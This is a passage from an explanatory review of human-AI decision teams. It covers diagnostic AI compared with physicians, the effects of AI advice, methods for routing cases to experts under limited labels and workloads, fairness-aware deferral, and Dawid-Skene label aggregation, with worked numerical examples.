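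### How far ahead are the newest diagnostic systems?

The gap between models and individual physicians has since grown much wider. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), a system called MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

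The results of such comparisons depend heavily on the physicians' working conditions. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticised an earlier version of the study, in which 21 physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues and were right only 20% of the time. Access to reference materials probably explains part of the improvement to 36% in the later version. But the physicians in that version still worked alone, whereas hospitals would normally refer such difficult cases to specialists or discuss them in a team.

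A comparison with single generalists doesn't measure what a varied group could add to the system. MAI-DxO missed about 52 of the 304 cases in the hard test. Physicians can raise the selection ceiling only on those 52, and their overall accuracy of 36% doesn't show how many of those they solved. A physician with that accuracy across all 304 cases could have solved anywhere from none to all of the 52.

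A group of physicians could therefore add anywhere from nothing to about ten percentage points. If the cases that MAI-DxO missed were impossible for everyone, five physicians would add nothing. If each physician independently solved 36% of the 52 missed cases, at least two of the five would name the correct diagnosis in about 59% of them, or 31 cases. Overruling the system whenever two physicians agreed on a different diagnosis could then add up to ten points, minus the cases where two physicians agreed on a wrong one. The true figure is probably well below ten, because cases that a strong system misses are likely to be hard for physicians too. Researchers could narrow the range by recruiting physicians from different specialties and publishing everyone's answers case by case.

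MAI-DxO has its own panel, but it is not very diverse. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a single language model plays five doctors, one of whom looks for flaws in the others' reasoning. This can catch a hasty conclusion, but all five have the same gaps in knowledge.

### One AI, many humans

If AI models tend to give similar answers, adding people to a team may help more than adding more models. A September 2026 study by Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, supports this idea. It compared how well 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students predicted which features of academic papers would go with a discussion of racial or gender inequality. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, where 1 meant a perfect match with the patterns that a machine-learning analysis found in the papers,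 and 0 meant no relation to them.

| Prediction task | Average person | Average model | All people pooled | All models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |

The average model was at least as accurate as the average person on all three tasks. Pooling improved the people's score by 0.15 to 0.22 and the models' score by only 0.06 to 0.13. On single features, this put the human crowd ahead, even when the two crowds were the same size, but only the lead on the first task was statistically clear. On pairs of features, the models started so far ahead that pooling didn't close the gap. On a fourth task, which used pairs of features for gender, individual people and individual models both did little better than chance.

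The human theories also varied more than the models' theories. Similarly, Zöller and colleagues found that language models agree with each other more than with physicians, and Steyvers and colleagues found higher correlations between pairs of image classifiers than between a classifier and a person.

A team that already has one strong model may therefore gain little from a second model that gives much the same answers. Several people could add more, even if each is weaker than the second model. But these results only compare an all-human crowd with an all-AI one, so they don't show how well one AI and many humans would do together. The task, predicting patterns in academic writing on inequality, was also unusual and may reward a variety of viewpoints more than reading an X-ray does.

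### What happens when experts see the model's answer first

The override arithmetic assumes that the experts answer independently of the model. In most deployments, experts see the model's answer before they decide. Seeing it can make each expert more accurate but leave the group with almost nothing to add to the model's answer.

Suppose the three experts who are each right 70% of the time see the 90% model's answer first, and each independently accepts it on a random half of cases. Their individual accuracy rises to (70 + 90)/2 = 80%. But all three now oppose the model only an eighth as often, because all three must have declined to accept its answer. The gain from overruling the model shrinks from one point to about 0.13 points, so the team's accuracy falls from 91.0% to 90.1%.

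Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar trade-off in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice were about 5.5 percentage points more accurate than people working alone. When the AI was wrong, they were about 5.3 points less accurate. The AI was right 77% of the time, so its advice helped on average, but it also made people worse at catching the AI's errors, which a team needs them to do.

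Seeing the same advice can make experts more alike in other ways. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight sleep professionals to mark brief disturbances in overnight recordings. AI assistance reduced the differences between their markings. Some of those differences were probably noise, which is useful to remove. However, the researchers measured part of the improvement against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI. By that measure, moving towards the AI's answers counts as an improvement even where an expert had a good reason to disagree.

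Advice can also make people's errors more varied. In *Tool and Trainer?*, AI assistance during diagnosis reduced a score for errors that participants shared from 47 to 26 and increased the gain from majority voting. One likely explanation is that the participants had the same knowledge gaps and the AI filled some of them, leaving mainly individual mistakes. Consistent with this explanation, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that AI assistance helped physicians most with the rarest diseases, where they were weakest on their own. However, wrong advice sometimes led them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

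Whether advice reduces diversity therefore depends on what the experts would have got wrong without it. But a team that already has the model needs people who can correct the model's errors, and experts whose errors differ more from one another's may not be able to do that.

### Is there a dominance trap?

Vaccaro and colleagues found average losses in both of their meta-analyses. In the 2024 analysis, however, human-AI teams lost accuracy where the AI was stronger and gained accuracy where the people were stronger. Most of this research tested one person receiving advice from one AI, so it shows how hard it is for an individual to improve on a stronger model, but not what several experts could do by pooling independent answers.

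Campagner and colleagues propose an explanation they call the dominance trap. When an AI is much more accurate than its users, they may come to rely on it too heavily and stop correcting its errors. Their evidence is that four of the seven clinical studies showed no synergy.

But the counts from those four studies suggest a different problem. The last two columns show how often clinicians switched from their own answer to the AI's.

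| Study | Clinicians first | AI alone | Final decision | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46 of 284 (16%) | 21 of 223 (9%) |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 173 (41%) | 12 of 83 (14%) |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 376 of 1,025 (37%) | 75 of 485 (15%) |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 184 of 534 (34%) | 61 of 397 (15%) |

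The clinicians rarely gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, but they much more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, all four sets of final decisions would have been more accurate. These clinicians relied on the AI too little, whereas the dominance trap describes people who rely on it too much.

The override arithmetic implies that a single clinician will struggle when the AI is more accurate. The clinician shouldn't overrule it on a yes-or-no question without some sign that the case is an exception. The clinicians overruled the AI far more often than their accuracy justified.

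In all seven studies, the clinicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the studies can't show whether seeing the AI's answer first would have made them too deferential. They do show that recording an independent answer isn't enough when the same person then makes the final decision, since people tend to defend an answer they have already given. A team has to combine the recorded answers by a rule or have someone else resolve the disagreement.

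### Independent answers first, and what they cost

Berger and colleagues tested a simple way to do this, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer separately, and the team accepts their answer if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. Berger and colleagues simulated these teams by pairing people who had answered without AI advice.

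The tree was more accurate than people who were shown the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. Explaining the AI's answers did not generally close the gap. The tree was clearly more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice and less accurate in three, all of which involved fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

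The tree did better because the second person had no earlier answer to defend. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. People who answered wrong and then saw the AI's correct advice accepted it only 34% of the time. The tree was worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time, whereas people who answered correctly and then saw the AI's wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time. The cases the AI got wrong were evidently hard for the second person too.

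The tree compares less favourably with the AI alone. The AI was right in disagreements on about 21% of all cases and wrong in disagreements on about 13%. The second person therefore replaced correct AI answers with wrong ones in 6.1% of all cases (0.29 × 21) and corrected wrong AI answers in another 6.1% (0.47 × 13). On these averages, the tree was no more accurate than the AI. In some datasets, though, it was more accurate than both the person and the AI.

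If the two people and the AI make errors independently, the tree is as accurate as a majority vote of the three. It improves on a model that is 90% accurate only if each person is right more than 75% of the time, and on a 95% accurate model only if each is right more than 81% of the time. If the experts are less accurate than this, the team needs to consult more of them before it overrules the model.

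Independent answers also take more expert time. The tree needed a second person on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the second role to the strongest experts, because they then see only the disputed cases. With a strong second person, the tree was 17 points more accurate than AI advice alone when the first person was among the weakest third of participants, and 5.6 points more accurate when the first person was among the strongest third. A weak second person made the tree less accurate than AI advice. In sleep scoring, Kraft and colleagues found that using the AI only to check finished work produced more accurate counts than having its help from the start, but it also took longer, and most participants preferred help from the start.

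A team can use fewer expert answers by asking experts one at a time and stopping as soon as one agrees with the model. In the example with a 90% model and three experts who are each right 70% of the time, the first expert opposes the model on 34% of cases, which go to a second expert. The first two both oppose it on 13%, which go to a third. The team needs 147 expert answers per 100 cases instead of 300, and its accuracy is still 91.0%. However, it gets only one more case right per 100 than the model would have alone. That may be worthwhile for cancer diagnoses, but it would be hard to justify for routine content moderation.

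## How can experts' strengths be learned from few labels and limited time?

Most of the training methods described so far need every expert's answer to every training case, but working teams divide their cases so that each one gets a single answer. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that if all n analysts in a fraud team review every case, the team gets through only 1/n as many. Ten analysts who can together review 1,000 purchases a day would review only 100.

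A team can learn to route cases from incomplete records, because it can estimate each expert's chance of being right on a given kind of case even if no two experts have seen the same case. Learning to pool answers requires records of how different experts answered the same case, so the team needs more than one expert to label at least some cases.

### Why gaps in the records are hard to fill

One shortcut is to fit a model to the cases an expert has labelled and use it to predict the expert's answers to the rest. Mozannar and Sontag suggested this for one expert, and Keswani and colleagues for several. Leitão and colleagues warn that it can fail when the labelled cases differ from the unlabelled ones, as they usually do. For example, fraud analysts see only the purchases that a model was unsure about, perhaps 5% of the total, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would judge ordinary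 purchases.

Selective assignment can make the worse of two experts look better. Suppose a senior radiologist is right on 98% of easy scans and 80% of hard ones, and a junior colleague is right on 90% and 60%. A coordinator gives the senior radiologist nine hard scans for every easy one, and the junior radiologist nine easy scans for every hard one. The senior radiologist's overall accuracy is then 81.8% and the junior's is 87%, although the junior is worse on both kinds of scan.

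If the data record which scans were hard, the team can compare the two radiologists on hard and easy scans separately. But if the coordinator judged difficulty from something outside the data, such as a phone call from the referring doctor, the team can't tell from the records alone which radiologist is better.

An allocation system biases the data used to train its successor, because it deliberately sends experts the cases that suit them. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) suggests periodically giving every expert some randomly chosen cases. These provide unbiased data for retraining. They also protect the strongest experts, whose measured accuracy would otherwise fall because the system gives them the hardest cases.

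### Learning from one answer per case

A team that can choose which experts to ask during training can correct exactly for the missing answers. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, start with cases whose reference labels are known. For each case, their algorithm picks one expert at random, with probability q, and requests that expert's answer with probability p. It sets p higher when the routing rules still under consideration disagree more about that expert.

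Each answer is then weighted by 1/(qp). With five experts, q is 1/5, and if p is 1/2, one answer counts ten times. On average this gives the same training loss as asking every expert, because an answer that would have contributed ℓ now contributes ℓ/(qp) with probability qp. The estimate is less stable, however, because it relies on fewer answers, each with more weight. In DeSalvo and colleagues' tests, the method matched the accuracy of full labelling with less than 40% of the queries, and the reduction was larger when there were more experts.

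Alves and colleagues use records in which each case has one expert's answer. They train a single model for the whole team to predict, from a case's features and an expert's identity, whether that expert will be right. The alternative is to train a separate model on each expert's cases. A shared model can learn from everyone's errors which kinds of cases are difficult, so it needs each expert's own record only to learn how that expert differs from the others.

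*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) handles missing answers with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the unknown quantities and refitting the model to those estimates.

### False specialists

Even perfectly random assignment leaves a team with few cases of each kind from each expert. Suppose five experts are all right 80% of the time on every kind of case. Each labels 40 cases, ten from each of four kinds. The standard error of an expert's score on one kind is

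√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) = 12.6 percentage points.

On a typical kind of case, the best of the five experts will appear to be right about 93% of the time and the worst about 65%. This difference is due entirely to chance, but it makes one expert look like a specialist and another look like they have a knowledge gap.

| Labelled cases per expert and kind | Standard error | Apparent accuracy of the best of five equal experts |
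|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | about 93% |
| 50 | 5.7 points | about 86% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | about 85% |
| 400 | 2.0 points | about 82% |

Mistaking a lucky expert for a specialist lowers the team's accuracy only when that expert takes cases from a more accurate member. Suppose that, on some kind of case, each of five experts is right 80% of the time and the model is right 88% of the time. The team knows the model's accuracy well because it can test the model on thousands of examples. With ten labels per expert, there is a 90% chance that at least one expert scores nine or ten out of ten. The team would then move these cases from the model to that expert and lose eight percentage points of accuracy. With 100 labels per expert, the chance of this mistake falls to about 6%.

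It takes many labels to find out which experts are better at a particular kind of case. If one expert is right on 90% of such cases and another on 80%, a team needs about 200 of them labeled by each expert to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance test.

An easier protection is to pull every small-sample score towards a typical value. If the team starts by crediting each expert with 20 imaginary cases, 16 of them right, a score of ten out of ten becomes (10 + 16) / (10 + 20) = 86.7%, and the cases still go to the model. A real specialist takes longer to identify, but 20 right answers out of 20 give 90%, which is enough to overtake the model.

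### Describing a new expert with a few examples

A hospital can't collect hundreds of labels from every temporary doctor. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a system on a group of experts so that it can adapt to a new expert from the same population. The new expert first labels a small "context set" of cases with known answers, which could be a few warm-up diagnoses before a shift. A neural network turns each labeled case into a list of numbers and averages these lists into a description of the expert. The system uses this description and the features of a new case to decide whether the expert or the classifier should answer.

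Plain averaging gives every example equal weight. A second version gives more weight to the examples most similar to the new case, so a person's record on cars matters most when the new picture shows a car.

One simulation shows why it isn't enough to model the average expert. Three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and the classifier did no better than chance on one cluster of cases. A system that modeled only the experts' average sent the same cases to whichever expert was on duty. The system that adapted to each expert sent no cases to the worst one and the whole difficult cluster to the best one.

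Tailor and colleagues also tested their method on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, with five simulated experts from the training group and five new ones. Adapting to each expert helped more when the experts differed more.

The context set for CIFAR-10 had only 50 images, or about five per class. This was enough because the experts differed so much. In the most diverse group, each expert was always right on one class and right only 19% of the time on the others. Differences between real experts are much harder to see in five images. Someone who is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting all five right, and someone who is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance.

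Tailor and colleagues still needed many labels from the experts in the training group. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* generates most of those labels instead. A network learns from a few examples per expert to predict whether that person will be right on a new image. It also learns from unlabelled images. When it is at least 95% confident in a prediction, it treats that prediction as a label and is trained to make the same prediction for a distorted copy of the image. If the network predicts that the expert will be right, it fills in the reference label, and otherwise it fills in a random wrong one. The adaptive system then trains on these generated labels.

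With 100 real labels from each of ten simulated experts, the better version reached 89.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and 82% for the experts. But a system that ignored the differences between experts reached 85.8%, so most of the improvement over the classifier did not depend on knowing which expert was on duty. When the experts were reliable on only two of the ten classes, every version did worse than the classifier alone, the adaptive versions by 0.9 to 3.6 points and the others by about 12.

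The simulated experts were always right on some classes and always wrong on the rest, so two examples per class were enough to show which classes each expert got right. Real experts don't always repeat their own answers, so a small starting set from them would contain inconsistencies, which can disproportionately damage the results, according to the paper.

### Limited hours and unequal mistakes

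When experts have limited time, a team can't always give each case to the expert who is best at it. Suppose experts A and B each have time for one of two cases. A would be right with probability 95% on the first and 90% on the second, and B with probability 94% and 60%. A is better on both, but giving A the first case, where A is most accurate, leaves B with the second and yields 1.55 correct answers on average. Giving A the second case and B the first yields 1.84. The team should use A where A's advantage over B is largest, which it can find only by assigning the cases together.

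Alves and colleagues build this into a system called DeCCaF. For each case in a batch, the classifier estimates its own chance of being right, and the shared model of the team estimates each expert's chance. A solver then searches for the assignment with the highest total of these estimates that gives every case to exactly one team member and meets each expert's quota. The quotas can change from day to day without retraining, whereas the penalty in Zhang and colleagues' system sets the classifier's share of the work during training.

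DeCCaF also gives costlier mistakes more weight in training. In its main test, on applications to open a bank account, wrongly rejecting a customer cost 5.7% as much as accepting a fraudster. Rejecting an application therefore has the lower expected cost when the chance of fraud is above 0.057 / 1.057 = 5.4%.

The applications were synthetic but modelled on real ones, and the nine fraud analysts were simulated. A first model flagged suspicious applications, using a threshold that wrongly flagged either 5% or 15% of legitimate customers. Each analyst had about 2,900 past decisions, with one analyst per application. The table shows the weighted total of errors per 100 flagged applications, counting one missed fraud as 1.

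| Who decides | 5% threshold | 15% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment to analysts and classifier | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Separate model for each analyst | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4% over six settings with different thresholds and prices, close to the gap between DeCCaF and the separate models. They attribute DeCCaF's advantage to modelling the analysts jointly. However, the system with separate models also differed in assigning cases one at a time, moving to the next-best analyst when the best had no capacity left, so some of the gain may come from the solver.

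DeCCaF did no better than random assignment in one setting, where a wrongful rejection cost only about 1% as much as a missed fraud. Its predictions of which analyst would be right were no better than chance there, probably because even thousands of labels included too few informative errors. Missed frauds accounted for nearly half the total cost but made up only 0.3% of the analysts' decisions, or about nine per analyst.

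### How many experts to ask, and whom

Some teams want a whole panel's opinion but can't ask every member. *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction* (Showalter, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that combines a classifier with a few expert votes to predict the panel's most common answer. The method learns how many expert votes the classifier's prediction is worth, then adds real votes as they arrive. It stops asking for votes when the estimated probability that its consensus prediction is right passes a chosen threshold.

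Suppose a panel has five members, there are two classes, and the classifier gives "abnormal" a probability of 90%. This prediction counts as three votes, split 2.7 to 0.3, and each class gets another half vote to represent general uncertainty. The starting tally is therefore 3.2 to 0.8, which implies an 87% chance that the panel's majority will say "abnormal". If the first expert says "abnormal", the chance rises to 95%, and the team might stop. If the first expert disagrees with the classifier, it falls to 56%, and the team should ask another expert.

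This method treats all the experts as interchangeable, so it decides how many to ask but not which ones. Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, add the experts' identities and the correlations between them. In their model, the classifier and each expert have a set of class probabilities for each case. The classifier's probabilities are visible, but each expert's are hidden, and the expert's vote is a random draw from them. With two classes, the model converts each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)) and assumes that these values follow a joint normal distribution across the experts and the classifier. The distribution's covariance matrix describes how strongly each pair tends to lean the same way.

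For each new case, the procedure is as follows:

1. The classifier's probabilities give a first indication of how each expert is likely to vote.
2. A program simulates the missing votes thousands of times, giving more weight to simulations that fit the votes already cast. This produces a probability for each possible consensus.
3. For every expert who hasn't voted, the program considers each answer that person might give and recalculates the consensus probabilities.
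4. The team asks the expert whose answer is expected to leave the least uncertainty.
5. It stops when the estimated chance of naming the wrong consensus falls below a threshold.

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures uncertainty. If the consensus is "abnormal" with probability 70%, the entropy is 0.88 bits. Suppose expert A usually votes like a colleague who has already answered. A has an 80% chance of saying "abnormal", which would raise the probability of an "abnormal" consensus to 75%. Otherwise, A's answer would lower it to 50%. The expected entropy after asking A is 0.85 bits. Expert B has a 60% chance of saying "abnormal", which would raise the probability from 70% to 95%. Otherwise, B's answer would lower it to 32.5%. The expected entropy after asking B is 0.54 bits, so the team should ask B. This can be the right choice even if A is more accurate.

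Kelly and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled as normal or abnormal, and on images of colon tissue that three pathologists had sorted into four classes. They compared it mainly with Showalter and colleagues' method, adapted to ask the experts with the best records first.

| | Chest X-rays | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the panel | 5 | 3 |
| Fewest votes that can guarantee a majority | 3 | 2 |
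| Average votes, earlier method | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| Average votes, Kelly and colleagues | 2.55 | 1.58 |

These are the average numbers of votes each method needed to name the correct consensus for every image in the test runs. The new method needed about half as many votes as asking the whole panel. On the X-rays, it averaged fewer than the three votes needed to be certain of a majority, so it must often have relied on the classifier and on what it had learned about the radiologists.

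The method is trained to match the experts' consensus rather than an independent reference label, so it reproduces the panel's mistakes. It makes the panel's opinion easier to obtain but can't make it more accurate. Whether the consensus is the right target is a separate question.

The zero error rate also calls for caution because the researchers varied the stopping threshold and saw afterwards which values gave no errors, whereas a hospital would have to choose a threshold in advance. The estimated error rates were reliable enough to make this practical, and the actual error was consistently well below the threshold. With a 1% threshold, the average number of votes per X-ray fell from 2.56 on the first 50 of 250 images to 1.57 on the last 50, as the system learned about its members.

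One of the three colon pathologists almost always voted with the majority, so always asking that person would take one vote per image instead of 1.58 and miss the consensus on fewer than 1 in 100 images. The team would first have to find out which pathologist that is. After that, much of the remaining effort would go to the rare images where the other two outvote that pathologist.

The model also becomes unwieldy when there are many classes. For five radiologists and a classifier, it requires 15 correlations with two classes and 1,431 with ten. Kelly and colleagues therefore used only small numbers of experts and classes.

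### Choosing whom to pay

Kelly and colleagues assume that every expert costs the same. Mallela, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *PLACO*, let costs differ and choose the whole group before anyone answers. Their framework starts with a table of each person's past errors and the classifier's probabilities for the new case. The estimated chance that a person will answer l is

Σ P(person answers l | true class y) × P(y according to the classifier), summed over the classes y.

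The framework guesses that each person will give their most likely answer, uses these guesses to choose a group, and asks only that group for real answers. It then combines these answers with the classifier's probabilities by Bayes' rule, assuming that everyone's errors are independent once the true class is known. A second version also keeps each case within a fixed budget.

In tests on two image collections, with 5 to 15 simulated people, the first version was about as accurate as a method given everyone's real answers before choosing, and it cost much less. The budgeted version was less accurate, especially with small teams. The guesses matched the real answers only 25% to 35% of the time, so they were apparently useful mainly for identifying reliable people, not for replacing their answers. The costs were random numbers unrelated to skill, and the classifiers were right only 57% and 43%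 of the time, which left many errors for people to correct. The framework needs labelled cases in advance to build the error tables.

PLACO's selection rule works against specialists. Apart from a fallback that always picks the highest-scoring person, it adds someone to the group only if they are right at least half the time overall and

φ + 2a > 1.5,

where φ is how often the person gives the guessed answer when the class the framework considers most likely is the true one, and a is their accuracy on their weakest class. A generalist who is right 70% of the time on every class scores 0.7 + 1.4 = 2.1 when the guess matches that class, and joins. A specialist who never errs on this kind of case but is right only 10% of the time on some other class scores at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, and stays out. For a team whose experts have different knowledge gaps, this rule would often pay the wrong people.

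## What if the experts share a bias, or supply the only available truth?

Experts who all make the same mistake on a case give the same answer, so a bias that everyone shares never shows up as disagreement. If most experts share the bias, they disagree with the few who don't, but it is the few without the bias who look unreliable.

Suppose moderators A, B and C judge the same 1,000 posts in one dialect, 800 harmless and 200 offensive. All three flag every offensive post. A and B mistake some of the dialect's ordinary slang for insults, and both flag the same 320 harmless posts (40%). C flags 80 harmless posts (10%), including 32 of those 320.

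The majority wrongly flags all 320 posts, whatever C says. It is right on 68% of posts, while C alone is right on 92%. But A and B always agree with each other, and C agrees with them on only 66.4% of posts. A manager who saw only these agreement rates would probably send C for retraining. If C had the same bias as A and B, the three would never disagree, and they would still be right on only 68% of posts.

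Experts with opposite biases produce disagreements that a model can settle, but when the experts share a bias, a majority vote makes the biased answer the team's official one. If they wrongly flag slang, for example, a model that learns from their answers will flag it too and add another vote for the same mistake.

### Training a team to serve every group

A team with trustworthy reference labels can find such a bias by measuring accuracy separately for each group. Ordinary training may still neglect a small group because that group contributes little to the average loss. Keswani and colleagues therefore proposed two variants of their joint framework in 2021. The balanced variant weights each group's average loss equally, however small the group. The minimax-fair variant minimises the loss of whichever group has the higher loss.

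In an invented example, 90% of posts come from a larger group and 10% from a smaller one. A team compares three ways of assigning posts to its members, using accuracy instead of loss for simplicity.

| Which method would choose it | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall accuracy | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Balanced variant | 90% | 85% | 89.5% | 87.5% |
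| Minimax-fair variant | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Treating groups more equally can reduce overall accuracy. Keswani and colleagues prove that, with two groups, the best minimax-fair solution never has a larger gap in loss between the groups than the best ordinary solution. Their proof also shows that the overall average loss is never lower than under the ordinary solution, and that the loss of the better-served group stays the same or rises.

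The variants were tested on about 25,000 Twitter posts, and a program identified which posts were in African-American English (AAE). Of the 20 simulated experts, 15 were less accurate on AAE posts and five were less accurate on the other posts.

| Simulated experts | Overall | Non-AAE posts | AAE posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89% | 86% | 96% |
| Ordinary joint framework | 92% | 89% | 97% |
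| Balanced variant | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Minimax-fair variant | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Most accurate experts judge every post | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The fair variants raised overall accuracy instead of lowering it. This isn't good evidence that fairness can be achieved without losing accuracy, because ordinary training most likely stopped well short of its best solution. The dialect headings may also be swapped. A randomly chosen committee scored slightly higher under the AAE heading, although most of the experts were worse at AAE posts, and the paper's text describes the classifier as better on non-AAE posts.

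The variants made no useful difference with real people. Keswani and colleagues paid 170 online workers to label 1,471 posts, with about ten answers per post.

| Real workers | Overall | Non-AAE posts | AAE posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 78% | 76% | 80% |
| Ordinary joint framework | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Balanced variant | 84% | 87% | 81% |
| Minimax-fair variant | 85% | 87% | 83% |

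A majority vote over all the answers to each post was right about 87% of the time, more often than any of these systems. The workers may have had little shared bias to correct, since they averaged 78% accuracy on non-AAE posts and 76% on AAE posts. Of the 170 workers, 92 did better on non-AAE posts, by 8.5 points on average, and 75 did better on AAE posts, by 7.1 points. But each worker labelled only 50 to 100 posts, so chance alone would produce gaps of roughly 7 to 10 points in workers who were equally good at both.

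Both variants also depend on the reference labels being correct, and here those labels were earlier annotators' judgements. If the annotators shared a prejudice against AAE, a team could score equally well on both dialects by reproducing that prejudice.

### When the experts also supply the training labels

Some organisations have no reference labels except those their own experts provide. A company that wants to automate part of its hiring might ask its employees to label the first applications, train a classifier on those labels, and later send difficult applications back to the same employees. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, call this a closed pipeline.

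Suppose 75% of the experts guess on applicants from one group and are always right about the other group, while the remaining 25% have the opposite weakness. If the allocation system starts by picking an expert at random, the team is right about 62.5% of the first group and 87.5% of the second. Training then gives more weight to experts whose answers match the team's. An expert who answers alone for the team always matches, and so gains weight whether the answer was right or wrong. The 2022 paper proves that this kind of training does not, on average, narrow the 25-point gap. Training on majority votes can be worse, since moderator C would lose weight on all 288 posts where only C was right.

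The paper's remedy is to start with outside information about who is likely to be right about whom, such as the dialect a moderator writes in, an employee's field of work, or each expert's results on a few carefully labelled posts. The allocation system initially favours the matching experts, so that the first training labels are mostly correct, and then learns from the team's answers as before. A more gradual version keeps mixing the outside information into the weights, with a share of T/(t + T) after t cases, where T controls how quickly that share fades.

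The outside information has to be fairly strong to narrow the gap much. In the hiring example, starting unsuitable experts at half the weight of suitable ones only reduces the gap from 25 points to 23, while starting them at a tenth of the weight reduces it to about 10.

In a moderation test with simulated experts, 30 of the 40 were weaker on one dialect and ten on the other. The researchers identified two suitable experts per dialect to the system. Compared with random committees, this raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on the worse-served dialect and from 79% to 82% overall. The worse-served dialect still trailed the other by 16 points, though the gap shrank when the researchers identified more suitable experts to the system. Real experts' backgrounds may predict their accuracy less well.

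### How Dawid and Skene infer the truth from agreement

A team without reference labels can learn something about its members' accuracy from how often they agree. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates when the true answers are unknown.

The idea is easiest to see with two classes and three experts who err independently and are equally accurate on both classes. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are pᵢ and pⱼ, their agreement rate is

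aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ),

which can be rearranged as

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

Three experts form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies. For expert 1,

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

If experts 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Then 2p₁ − 1 = 0.8, so expert 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for expert 2 and 70% for expert 3.

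But the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would mean that the experts are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The agreement rates fit both solutions equally well. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that choosing between them requires something from outside the data, such as an assumption that a particular annotator is informative.

The full method lets each expert have different error rates for each class. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes these as a confusion matrix, a table of how often the expert gives each answer for each true class. The program alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the tables:

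1. Take the majority vote as the provisional truth.
2. Use the provisional truth to fill in every expert's confusion matrix and the share of cases in each class.
3. For each case, recalculate the probability of each class k, which is proportional to πₖ × ∏ θₘ(answer given k). Here πₖ is the share of class k, and θₘ is the rate in expert m's table for the answer that expert gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities as the provisional truth until the results settle.

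The Dawid-Skene method of combining labels can work well when annotators' errors are independent. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five good and seven mediocre annotators, with three labels per item. Dawid-Skene recovered 88.7% of the true labels, and majority voting recovered 85.4%. In another simulation, where people's errors depended on the true class, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% and majority voting 79.4%. But Wong and colleagues cite two comparisons on real data, one of seven methods and one of 17, in which no method was consistently the best.

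### How shared errors mislead the method

For the three moderators, the method gets nearly everything wrong.

| | Truth | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A and B | 68% | 100% |
| Accuracy of C | 92% | 66.4% |
| Share of posts that are offensive | 20% | 52% |

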